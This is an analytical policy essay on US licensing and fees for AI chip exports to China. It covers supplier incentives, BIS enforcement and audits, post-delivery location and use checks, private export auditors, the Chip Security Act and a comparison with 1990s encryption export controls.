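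Reputation would also give the supplier more reason to check. Evidence that its chips had reached a weapons laboratory could bring lawsuits, hostile hearings in Congress and tighter rules on its other products. If these cost the company $1 billion and the chance of discovery were 5%, they would add $50 million to M. A scandal doesn't require a successful prosecution, so its probability might be higher than 5%.

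Staff incentives probably work in the other direction. The model treats the company as one decision-maker, but a salesperson on a 1% commission would earn $3 million from selling the 10,000 diverted chips. The company might lose its licence two years later, after that person had left. A compliance officer who stops the sale may get no bonus and may anger the sales department. The people in charge of a sale can therefore have good reason not to check end use, even when the company has good reason to. Prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations are among the few penalties aimed directly at individuals.

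### Other ways to charge

The government could raise money from export licences in ways that do less to weaken the supplier's reason to check end use. The table shows M, in millions of dollars, for several designs applied to the same example. A negative number means that letting the diversion happen is more profitable for the supplier.

| Design | M at a 5% chance of being caught | M at a 2% chance |
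|---|---:|---:|
| No charge | 142.5 | −78 |
| 25% revenue share on all chips | 105 | −48 |
| 25% revenue share that diverted chips escape | 30 | −123 |
| 25% charge borne by the buyer, with sales unchanged | 142.5 | −78 |
| The same charge, with lawful sales down 20% | 75 | −105 |
| 25% share of profit, with checking costs deductible | 152.5 | −74 |
| Flat fee of $750 million a year | 30 | −123 |
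| Flat fee of $2.25 billion, paid in advance | 142.5 | −78 |
| Inspection fee of $20 million a year that doubles the chance of being caught | 504 | 67 |
| Refundable deposit of $750 million | 180 | −63 |

If the buyer paid the 25% on top of the $30,000 price, the supplier's profit per chip would not change, and M would stay at $142.5 million as long as buyers ordered the same number of chips. But they might order fewer, and a fall in lawful sales would shrink the bond. An 11% drop would reduce M as much as making the supplier pay the 25%. The higher price could also make smuggled chips more attractive. Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to buyers.

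It was originally unclear whether Trump's 25% was a share of proceeds or of profits, and the difference matters for checking. A supplier pays the full cost of its checks under a revenue share, but under a profit share it could deduct that cost, so the government would in effect pay a quarter of it. The supplier would still bear the whole fine. It would therefore spend up to $152.5 million on checks before the deduction, slightly more than with no charge at all. But profit is easier to manipulate than revenue, for example by assigning general research costs to the supplier's Chinese business.

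A flat fee of $750 million a year would raise as much as a 25% revenue share on lawful sales. Franchise theory favours fixed fees because the seller keeps all the income from extra effort, but here the supplier would also keep the full $22,500 from each extra diverted chip. And because a supplier that lost its licence would stop paying the fee, the licence would be worth $4.5 billion instead of $6.75 billion. An annual fee is therefore as bad for M as a revenue share that isn't collected on diverted chips.

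This result depends on when the supplier pays. If it paid the whole $2.25 billion in advance as a non-refundable fee, losing the licence would no longer save it any fees, and M would return to $142.5 million. However, few suppliers would want to risk that much money on a market that Beijing can close.

**A fee for inspections.** A user fee raises M if it pays for inspections that make diversion more likely to be detected. Suppose a fee of $20 million a year doubles the chance of detection. If that chance starts at 5%, M rises from $142.5 million to $504 million. If it starts at 2%, M rises from −$78 million to $67 million, and no other design in the table makes M positive in that case. The government could also keep its 25% revenue share, and M would still be $354 million with a 10% chance of detection.

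Both the $20 million and the doubling are invented. If inspectors could not get into the data centres, the fee would achieve nothing and would slightly reduce the value of the licence. Congress may also have to change the law first, because ECRA bans fees.

The supplier could instead post a $750 million deposit, which the government would return with interest after several years unless it found diversion. At a 5% chance of being caught, this would add $37.5 million to M. The deposit works like an additional fine, so it is of limited use when detection is poor. At a 2% chance, the deposit would have to reach $3.9 billion to bring M up to zero. A court might also object if forfeiting the deposit took the total penalty above ECRA's maximum.

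The government may do better to ask the buyer for a deposit. A Chinese cloud company is hard to fine, but that would matter much less if the government already held its money.

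## Whether a government that takes a share checks less

The supplier takes the chance of being caught as given, but the government largely sets it by deciding how many inspectors to employ and what to do about the violations they find. A government that takes a percentage of sales earns more when it approves more of them, and it loses the payments if an inspection leads it to cancel a licence. Critics of the charge on AI chips therefore expect officials to approve sales they should refuse and to avoid looking hard for diversion.

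### The arguments over the charge

Members of both parties objected as soon as the 15% deal on the H20 became public. As Gordon reported in *U.S.-China chip war* (2025), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to license technology that will improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, thought China and US allies would conclude that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

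Ed Gresser, a former US trade official at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, set out the worry more fully in *'Export control' decisions ought to be made on 'national security' grounds* (2025). BIS decided almost 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023, about 100 a day. For each, officials had to judge how much a refusal would slow an adversary and how much the lost sales would hurt American research. Gresser argued that a revenue interest could distort these judgements, leading officials to approve a risky sale because it pays or hold up a harmless one because the company won't pay. He also expected corruption, since both sides would know that money could ease approval. He predicted this from incentives and offered no measurements.

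Former Commerce Department officials say that the department's experts had little part in the decision. One told CBS News (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*) that staff learned from *The New York Times* that the H20 and H200 could go to China, and that Trump and Huang had clearly made the decision between them. If so, the officials whose judgement Gresser wanted to protect were not consulted, though that doesn't show that money was the reason.

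The administration's main argument is about technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that Huawei would otherwise set the standard in emerging markets. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a similar argument about the H200 in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

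The other argument is that the public should profit. Cameron reports Huang's testimony that Trump saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Bessent called the 15% deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries.

The technology argument is a reason to sell the chips, but not to charge for them. Lutnick made it weeks before Nvidia agreed to pay anything. Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the 15% was an add-on to licences the administration had already signalled as part of its trade truce with Beijing. This timing suggests that money did not cause the H20 decision. The H200 decision is harder to judge because Trump announced the permission and the 25% together. But revenue is clearly not the only consideration, because the government still bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China even though Huang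 has said he would pay the same percentage on them.

### Who receives the money

BIS does not appear to receive any of the tariff, because the money goes to the Treasury and Congress funds the bureau separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill, would fund the Commerce Department from money in the Treasury "not otherwise appropriated". The bill would let another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, keep and spend $12 million of its own fees, but only through an explicit exception to the law on government receipts.

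If Nvidia's sales in the October quarter produced $600 million in tariff, that one quarter would have paid for BIS's entire fiscal 2026 budget, about $235 million, two and a half times. But an extra licence gives BIS staff more conditions to enforce and no more money to enforce them, so their budget gives them no reason to approve sales.

Their superiors may see it differently. Lutnick runs the department that contains BIS, and both he and Kessler serve a president who negotiated the charge himself and can present it as a success. An official who finds that a large Chinese buyer has misused its chips would bring bad news about the President's deal. This pressure would exist even if the charge raised little money.

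The tariff hardly matters to the federal government as a source of revenue. At $600 million a quarter, it would bring in $2.4 billion a year, about 0.05% of the more than $5 trillion the government collects. But if sales reached the $100 billion a year that Huang says Nvidia has left behind in China, a 25% charge could raise up to $25 billion, which a president would find much harder to give up.

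The Treasury Department has supported stricter controls, contrary to the simplest version of the worry, even though it holds the money, which it cannot spend without Congress. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the stricter remote-access rule of November 2026. Bessent, who had wanted to extend the revenue deal, also publicly blamed Commerce for failing to act against suspected smuggling.

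The charge probably discourages officials from cancelling licences more than it discourages them from inspecting. In the earlier example of a supplier's choice, the government would collect $2.25 billion over the remaining three years of licensed sales, while the maximum fine would be $600 million. A government that cared only about money would look for violations, collect the fine and leave the licence in place. If suppliers came to expect this, they would lose most of their reason to check.

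### What BIS can check

BIS makes few inspections for the volume of trade it polices. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide and that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That region includes Malaysia and Singapore, two of the countries where BIS sees a high risk of chip diversion. BIS has since increased its checks, making 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, but only 54 of those took place before it decided on a licence, according to Mondaq.

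Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. The administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) gives the enforcement part of the request:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
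| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The House bill would provide the full $450 million, $215 million more than in fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate version would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

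Export control officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the fiscal 2025 checks. If the 25 officials abroad did all of those, each made about 65 that year. At that rate, 65 officials would make about 4,200 a year. That would still be few checks for millions of exports, but it could make a real difference for AI chips, which are concentrated in far fewer places.

The government has asked to more than double its enforcement budget, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying not to find diversion. Lutnick wanted 290 new agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. He also gave Congress a financial reason to fund them, testifying in April that new agents would pay for themselves because fines bring in "way, way more revenue", according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

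Whether he is right depends on the year. BIS counted $324 million in penalties in 2025, well above the cost of its enforcement unit, but only $16 million in 2024. A few cases account for most of the money. A $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence Design Systems made up almost nine-tenths of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. Fines also encourage cases against rich American companies, but give BIS little reason to visit a small reseller in Malaysia or confirm that a compliant data centre still has its chips.

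The department's treatment of its existing staff is less encouraging than its budget request. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the main expert on chips. Commerce also moved some BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, according to *The Atlantic*, as summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Three or four of the bureau's fewer than 200 agents typically served on the detail at a time. Commerce called the assignments temporary and cited threats against Lutnick.

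### The inspector general's audits

The Commerce Department's inspector general published an audit in June 2026 of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. In these checks, a specialist picks a shipment, an officer visits the user, and the specialist recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete the check, unverified. BIS is supposed to put users rated unfavourable or unverified on a watch list, and an unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

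BIS approved 642 of these checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Companies made about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in that time. The coverage was therefore about 0.007%, or one check for every 14,600 exports, though the auditors describe it as less than 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS, because the total appears to include ordinary goods that nobody would want to inspect. The annual number ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

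The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Officers had completed most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure, and half of these cases had been open for more than a year. BIS had also failed to put Chinese parties from 13 unsatisfactory checks on its watch list. Its managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the computer system cannot send reminders about overdue checks.

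BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not taken adequate action. It replied that these checks are only one part of enforcement, and that the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the last one.

All 642 checks date from before the government charged for any chip licence, so revenue cannot explain why there were so few. But the same neglect would make it hard to notice if officials began to check less. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and none prepared a risk assessment. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

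Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 ended with an unfavourable rating and 94 ended unverified, together about one in five. BIS chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the proportion would be lower among exports in general. Punishment is slow because, the auditors found, an investigation generally takes four to five years, while an export licence normally lasts four.

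### What enforcement on chips suggests

The clearest sign of weaker enforcement since the first charge is a gap in additions to the Entity List. BIS added 142 entities in fiscal 2025. According to CBS News, it added none for more than a year after 9 October 2025, the first gap of that length since 2008. A former official said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, but that Commerce's leaders took no action.

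Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible export violations, is the best-known case. BIS agents inspected it in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month. BIS did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. The two departments reject the accusation of neglect and cite 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

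Even if the former officials are right, revenue is a poor explanation. Chips smuggled through Malaysia escape the tariff and compete with licensed H200s, on which the government collects, so a government interested only in money would have cracked down hardest in Southeast Asia. Diplomacy fits the facts at least as well, since the administration was already relaxing export controls in 2025 as part of trade talks with Beijing. Former staff also told CBS News that Kessler made even minor decisions himself, which could have caused delays.

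The charge is more likely to affect how officials treat licensed buyers in China. BIS has approved large H200 purchases by Alibaba and Tencent, although the Pentagon designates both as Chinese military companies. Evidence of misuse by either could put a large taxable order at risk. This cannot be tested yet because BIS's latest annual figures on checks end in September 2025, before the deliveries. The inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026, and its findings may provide the first real evidence.

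### Police budgets and tobacco payments

Economists have measured how other enforcement bodies respond to money. Many US states let police keep much of the property they seize in drug cases. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2007) combined data on police seizures and county spending. They found that counties recouped part of the seizure money by cutting the police's regular funding, and that police responded to what they kept after these cuts rather than to the share the law promised them.

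By that standard, the tariff should have little direct effect on BIS, which keeps none of it. The study also suggests a problem with paying for inspections through a user fee. If Congress cut BIS's ordinary budget by the amount of the fee, companies would pay more and BIS would make no more inspections. The comparison is limited because police seize property by enforcing the law, while the chip tariff brings in money when a permitted sale goes ahead.

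Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, studied traffic tickets in North Carolina counties over several years. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. This supports Lutnick's view that governments enforce more when fines bring in revenue. It is weaker evidence about a charge on sales, which gives a government a reason to enforce less. Losing the chip tariff would also matter far less to the federal government than a revenue shortfall does to a county.

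Tobacco is closer to the chip charge, although the evidence is an episode, not a measurement. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette makers pay most US states every year, and the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of dozens of states, which had earlier sued the industry, urged the court to reduce the bond to protect the company's ability to pay. But states also kept raising cigarette taxes and restricting smoking, so the money did not stop them from regulating.

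The US government would be in a similar position if it owned part of Nvidia. Trump said in early December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake, though White House officials had not yet raised the idea with the company, according to Cameron. The tariff gives the government a financial interest only in chips that pass through US customs. As a shareholder, it would also profit from chips sold to resellers in Southeast Asia, including any that smugglers later took to China.

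## Checking chips after delivery, and what it costs

Even with the larger budget it has asked for, BIS could visit only a small fraction of the places that hold exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think could be running within about a year without many more government inspectors. BIS could carry out many of these itself. It could also require exporters to do some of them as a licence condition, or leave them to independent auditors it accredits, although no accreditation system exists yet.

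| Check | Subject | Who could carry it out | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | BIS or auditor | High | Established | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | Location | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
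| Video walkthrough | Location | BIS or auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Location | BIS or auditor chooses, owner sends | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Response time to known servers | Location | Chipmaker builds the system, exporter or user runs the check | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Ownership research (enhanced KYC) | Identity | Exporter, auditor or screening service | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
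| Audit of the exporter's KYC work | Identity | Auditor or screening service, with BIS review | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Auditor | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audit of computing supplied to cloud customers | Use | Cloud provider reports to BIS or an auditor | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

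A check rated "high" for effectiveness is hard to evade for a well-funded body linked to a state, a company buying through fronts, or a broker that exists to resell chips illegally. A sophisticated actor can get round a "medium" check, and a moderately well-funded one can defeat a "low" check alone. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Of the three checks rated "high", only on-site inspection has a track record. Determined people can cheat both inspections and location checks, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods.

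### Where the chip is

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends the export licence, a list of its chips by serial number, a plan of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, and photograph what they find. They need a reliable record of what should be there. BIS can add up how many chips companies have shipped to a site, but it cannot tell from that total how many the site holds now. Even without a reliable record, a visit can be useful, because an inspector who expects thousands of servers and finds a building too small for them has good reason to open an investigation.

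The sample can be small. If 5% of the chips on a large site's list are missing, an inspector who asks to see 59 chips picked at random from the list has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are missing, the inspector has to ask for 299 to have the same chance. These numbers barely change with the size of the site, so checking a site with 100,000 chips need not take much longer than checking one with 10,000.

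Inspectors can avoid travelling by using video, either watching through fixed cameras or directing staff who carry a camera through the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in sealed housings, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. The IAEA's early approach relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Visits to licensed data centres have the same limitation, because inspectors there cannot see chips that went elsewhere. They will notice that chips are missing only if they know how many the supplier sent.

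A third way to check location is to make the owner send in a chip. BIS would keep a central register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country. Data centres already remove chips when they replace faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 H200s, roughly what ByteDance received in August, would replace 45 in a normal year. If someone had diverted 5% of them, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

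The register does not exist, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Chinese authorities might well object to a Chinese company handing over chips at an American embassy on two days' notice.

The last method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 400 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network also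 causes delays.

This would be cheap for a chipmaker. The software in the chip would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. But a chip can reply only when it is installed, switched on and connected, so the method would reveal nothing about the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November.

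### Who the customer is

Exporters' usual KYC checks consist mostly of collecting documents, such as a company's address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add research into who owns the customer. The exporter would obtain the names and shareholdings of the ultimate owners, the parent companies, the directors and the addresses of the data centres, then compare them with the Entity List and other US lists of restricted parties, probably through a commercial service that searches corporate records. Such a search should find links like the ties between New Matrix, the H200 assembler with the empty office, and a firm on the Entity List. However, it depends on the quality of the records, and because it describes the customer at the time of sale, it will miss later changes of ownership.

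An audit of the KYC work checks whether the exporter did this research. The exporter would upload a report on each customer that buys more than a set number of chips, and BIS's computers would compare the reports with licences and shipping records. If the records showed 5,000 chips going to a customer with no report, BIS would know which exporter to ask about the missing report. For sales through resellers, this would be useful only if someone in the chain knew the final customer.

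### What the customer does with it

Checks on use are the least developed, although the controls are ultimately meant to govern use. The simplest check is to compare the customer's declaration with its company filings and annual reports. An order for thousands of chips from a small biology laboratory, for example, ought to raise questions. But a weapons programme could use a front company with a plausible business, so the method rates "low".

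Auditors could also measure how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer, using its billing records and the logs that show which chips it assigned to whom. The formula is

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 30 days and keeps them busy 40% of the time (invented figures). Each chip can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the customer would use about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At this rate, the customer would pass that threshold in about five months.

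Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the remote-access rule of November 2026 and presented these audits as a tool for later. The rule makes the audits more relevant, although for its threshold, the logs of who had which chips would matter more than the total number of operations.

Providers already collect most of this information for billing, and Ansari rates the method as deployable now. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a company that rents from five providers may look small to each of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

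It is harder to tell what the operations were for. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to avoid detection. Even a perfect version would only show that a customer was training a model, which a hospital and an army might both do. Some of the most dangerous uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need much computing power, so a check that focuses on the largest customers could miss them.

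### Hiring private inspectors

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Citing this estimate, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that most of the inspecting be done by private export auditors, who would work roughly as financial auditors do. For certain exports, the importer would have to hire a firm accredited by BIS, which would also approve each firm's plan for detecting diversion. The auditor would make random visits, count the servers, examine a few closely and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. It could also develop cheaper methods.

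BIS could require an audit as a condition of a licence. It could also offer a licence exception, which would let a company sell without a licence if it hired an approved auditor. Large accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could apply for accreditation. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could then run it.

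BIS can penalise an auditor that fails to carry out its approved plan, but apparently not one that follows the plan and still misses a large diversion. This is reasonable if the plan is good, so it is very important that BIS approves only good plans.

### Checking the arithmetic

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

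The figures are consistent with each other. At 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, $2.5 million comes to about $3,000 per inspection. If that $2.5 million is 0.005% of the purchase value, the million chips cost $50 billion, or $50,000 each, which is more than an H200 costs. At $25,000 a chip, the audits would cost 0.01% of the purchase value.

Seventy inspections a month would be enough only if sites held many chips each. Auditors would make 420 visits in six months. If they visited a different site each time, they would cover 95% of a million chips only if those sites held an average of about 2,260 each. If they chose sites at random to keep the visits unpredictable, they would visit some sites several times and others not at all. Sites of equal size would then have to hold about 7,100 chips each to reach 95%. Large AI data centres hold that many, but a small reseller's customers may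 not. The estimate also assumes that auditors will detect a diversion when they visit the site it came from, which is much more likely if a thousand servers are missing than if one chip is.

A 25% charge on the same $50 billion would be $12.5 billion, or 5,000 times the yearly cost of the audits. The table shows how far that ratio falls under less favourable assumptions. In the "small sites" rows, the million chips are spread evenly over 5,000 sites and auditors visit 95% of them every six months. The $40,000 price for a week-long visit by two inspectors is the invented figure from the earlier discussion of user fees.

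| Case | Visits a year | Cost per visit | Total per year | Share of purchase value | 25% charge as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original estimate | 840 | $3,000 | $2.5 million | 0.005% | 5,000 |
| Small sites | 9,500 | $3,000 | $28 million | 0.057% | 440 |
| Expensive visits | 840 | $40,000 | $34 million | 0.067% | 370 |
| Small sites and expensive visits | 9,500 | $40,000 | $380 million | 0.76% | 33 |

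Aarne and Grunewald call their cost an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods. That seems too confident, since $3,000 has to cover travel, the visit and a report. The comparison with the tariff also needs adjusting, because an importer pays the tariff once but would pay for audits every year. Over five years, the original estimate comes to 0.025% of the purchase value, a thousandth of the 25% tariff. Even the most expensive case in the table costs less than 1% of the chips' price a year, so cost is a poor reason to leave AI chips unchecked.

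Audits on this scale would also give the supplier a stronger financial reason to stop diversion. If audits raised the chance of discovering the diversion in the earlier example from 20% to 95%, and nothing else changed, the supplier's gain from stopping it would rise from $142.5 million to about $1.5 billion without a revenue share, and from $105 million to about $1.1 billion with one.

### When the importer pays the auditor

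Under this proposal, importers choose and pay the auditors who are supposed to catch their violations. An importer with something to hide will look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The low cost of the audits makes this worse. If an auditor kept a fifth of its fees as profit (an invented margin), it would earn $500,000 a year from auditing a million chips. The 10,000 diverted chips in the earlier example were worth $300 million. A buyer could bribe the auditor to overlook them with ten years' profit, which is less than 2% of the chips' value. A large firm with a reputation to protect in other markets would be harder to corrupt, because it would risk far more than its income from chip audits.

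But the work may go to smaller audit firms rather than large ones. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* that when regulation required companies to have audits, the extra demand came from smaller companies with little reason to want one, and smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met it. Breuer and colleagues conclude that low-quality audits may limit what such mandates achieve. A small chip importer that needs an auditor's signature to receive its order would be a similar customer.

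Some evidence from factory inspections is more encouraging. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) analysed thousands of audits of working conditions in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Suppliers were more likely to improve when the auditors were highly trained, when the buyer took a cooperative approach, and when the supplier faced outside pressure to comply in its own country. Training would probably help chip auditors too. Cooperation is less promising for chips, because smugglers break the rules deliberately, while a factory may break a safety rule through ignorance.

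These findings are about the quality of audits and what makes companies improve, and do not settle how much it matters who pays for an audit. The conflict of interest is still clear enough to justify BIS guarding against it, as it does with its independence rules for the laboratories that test H200s. The supplier still chooses the laboratory, but that matters less than it would for an auditor reporting on a building abroad, because another laboratory could repeat the measurements.

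BIS could go further and assign auditors itself, at a fixed price, so that leniency would not win them business. It could also repeat some of their visits. Repeating one in 20 would mean 42 visits a year per million chips, a modest addition to the 1,840 checks that BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025. Importers should probably keep paying the auditor directly, because if BIS collected the money and passed it on, the payment might break ECRA's ban on licence fees.

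Auditors would also have to get into the data centres. BIS can make access a condition of sale, and US officials already carry out some checks in China. But the Chinese government, which is already suspicious of Nvidia's chips, could forbid Chinese companies to admit foreign auditors. The proposal is therefore likely to work better for chips in Malaysia than for the licensed H200s in China.

### The Chip Security Act

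Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate text, on the US Congress website, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that advanced chips have a mechanism for verifying their location. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

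The bill has since become more flexible and slower. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Location signals are another option, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Export auditors might therefore be enough to meet the bill's requirement, without any new technology in the chip.

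The committee's version gives the department a year to require a mechanism and to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department has two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to these deadlines and to the word "periodic", which does not require inspections to be unannounced. The bill allows but does not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user.

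Chipmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

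As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Negotiators have agreed to include three measures in the annual defence bill, of which this is the one on chip smuggling, although the version the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland reports that the measure changed little in the negotiations and would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both houses and the President still have to approve this one. In November the administration had not endorsed the chip measures, according to The Korea Times.

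If the one-year deadline is still in the final text and the bill becomes law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Under the committee's wording, it would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. An H200 that reached a Chinese data centre before the requirement applied would be covered only if someone later re-exported it or transferred it within China.

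## Cryptography licences granted in return for key recovery and reports

The Chip Security Act could make chip companies change their products before exporting them. The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, which protects a bank's payments but can also hide a foreign army's orders. The government wanted to keep reading such orders, so it favoured exports of encryption that was weak enough to break or that gave the authorities a way to get the key.

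### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most strong encryption under its rules for weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the products. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an independent study that Congress requested from the National Research Council, concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. The controls gave the government this access because any company that wanted to export had to explain its product in detail.

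The strength of encryption depends partly on key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's lighter rules. The Council found no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every possible key in 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, because there are 65,536 times as many.

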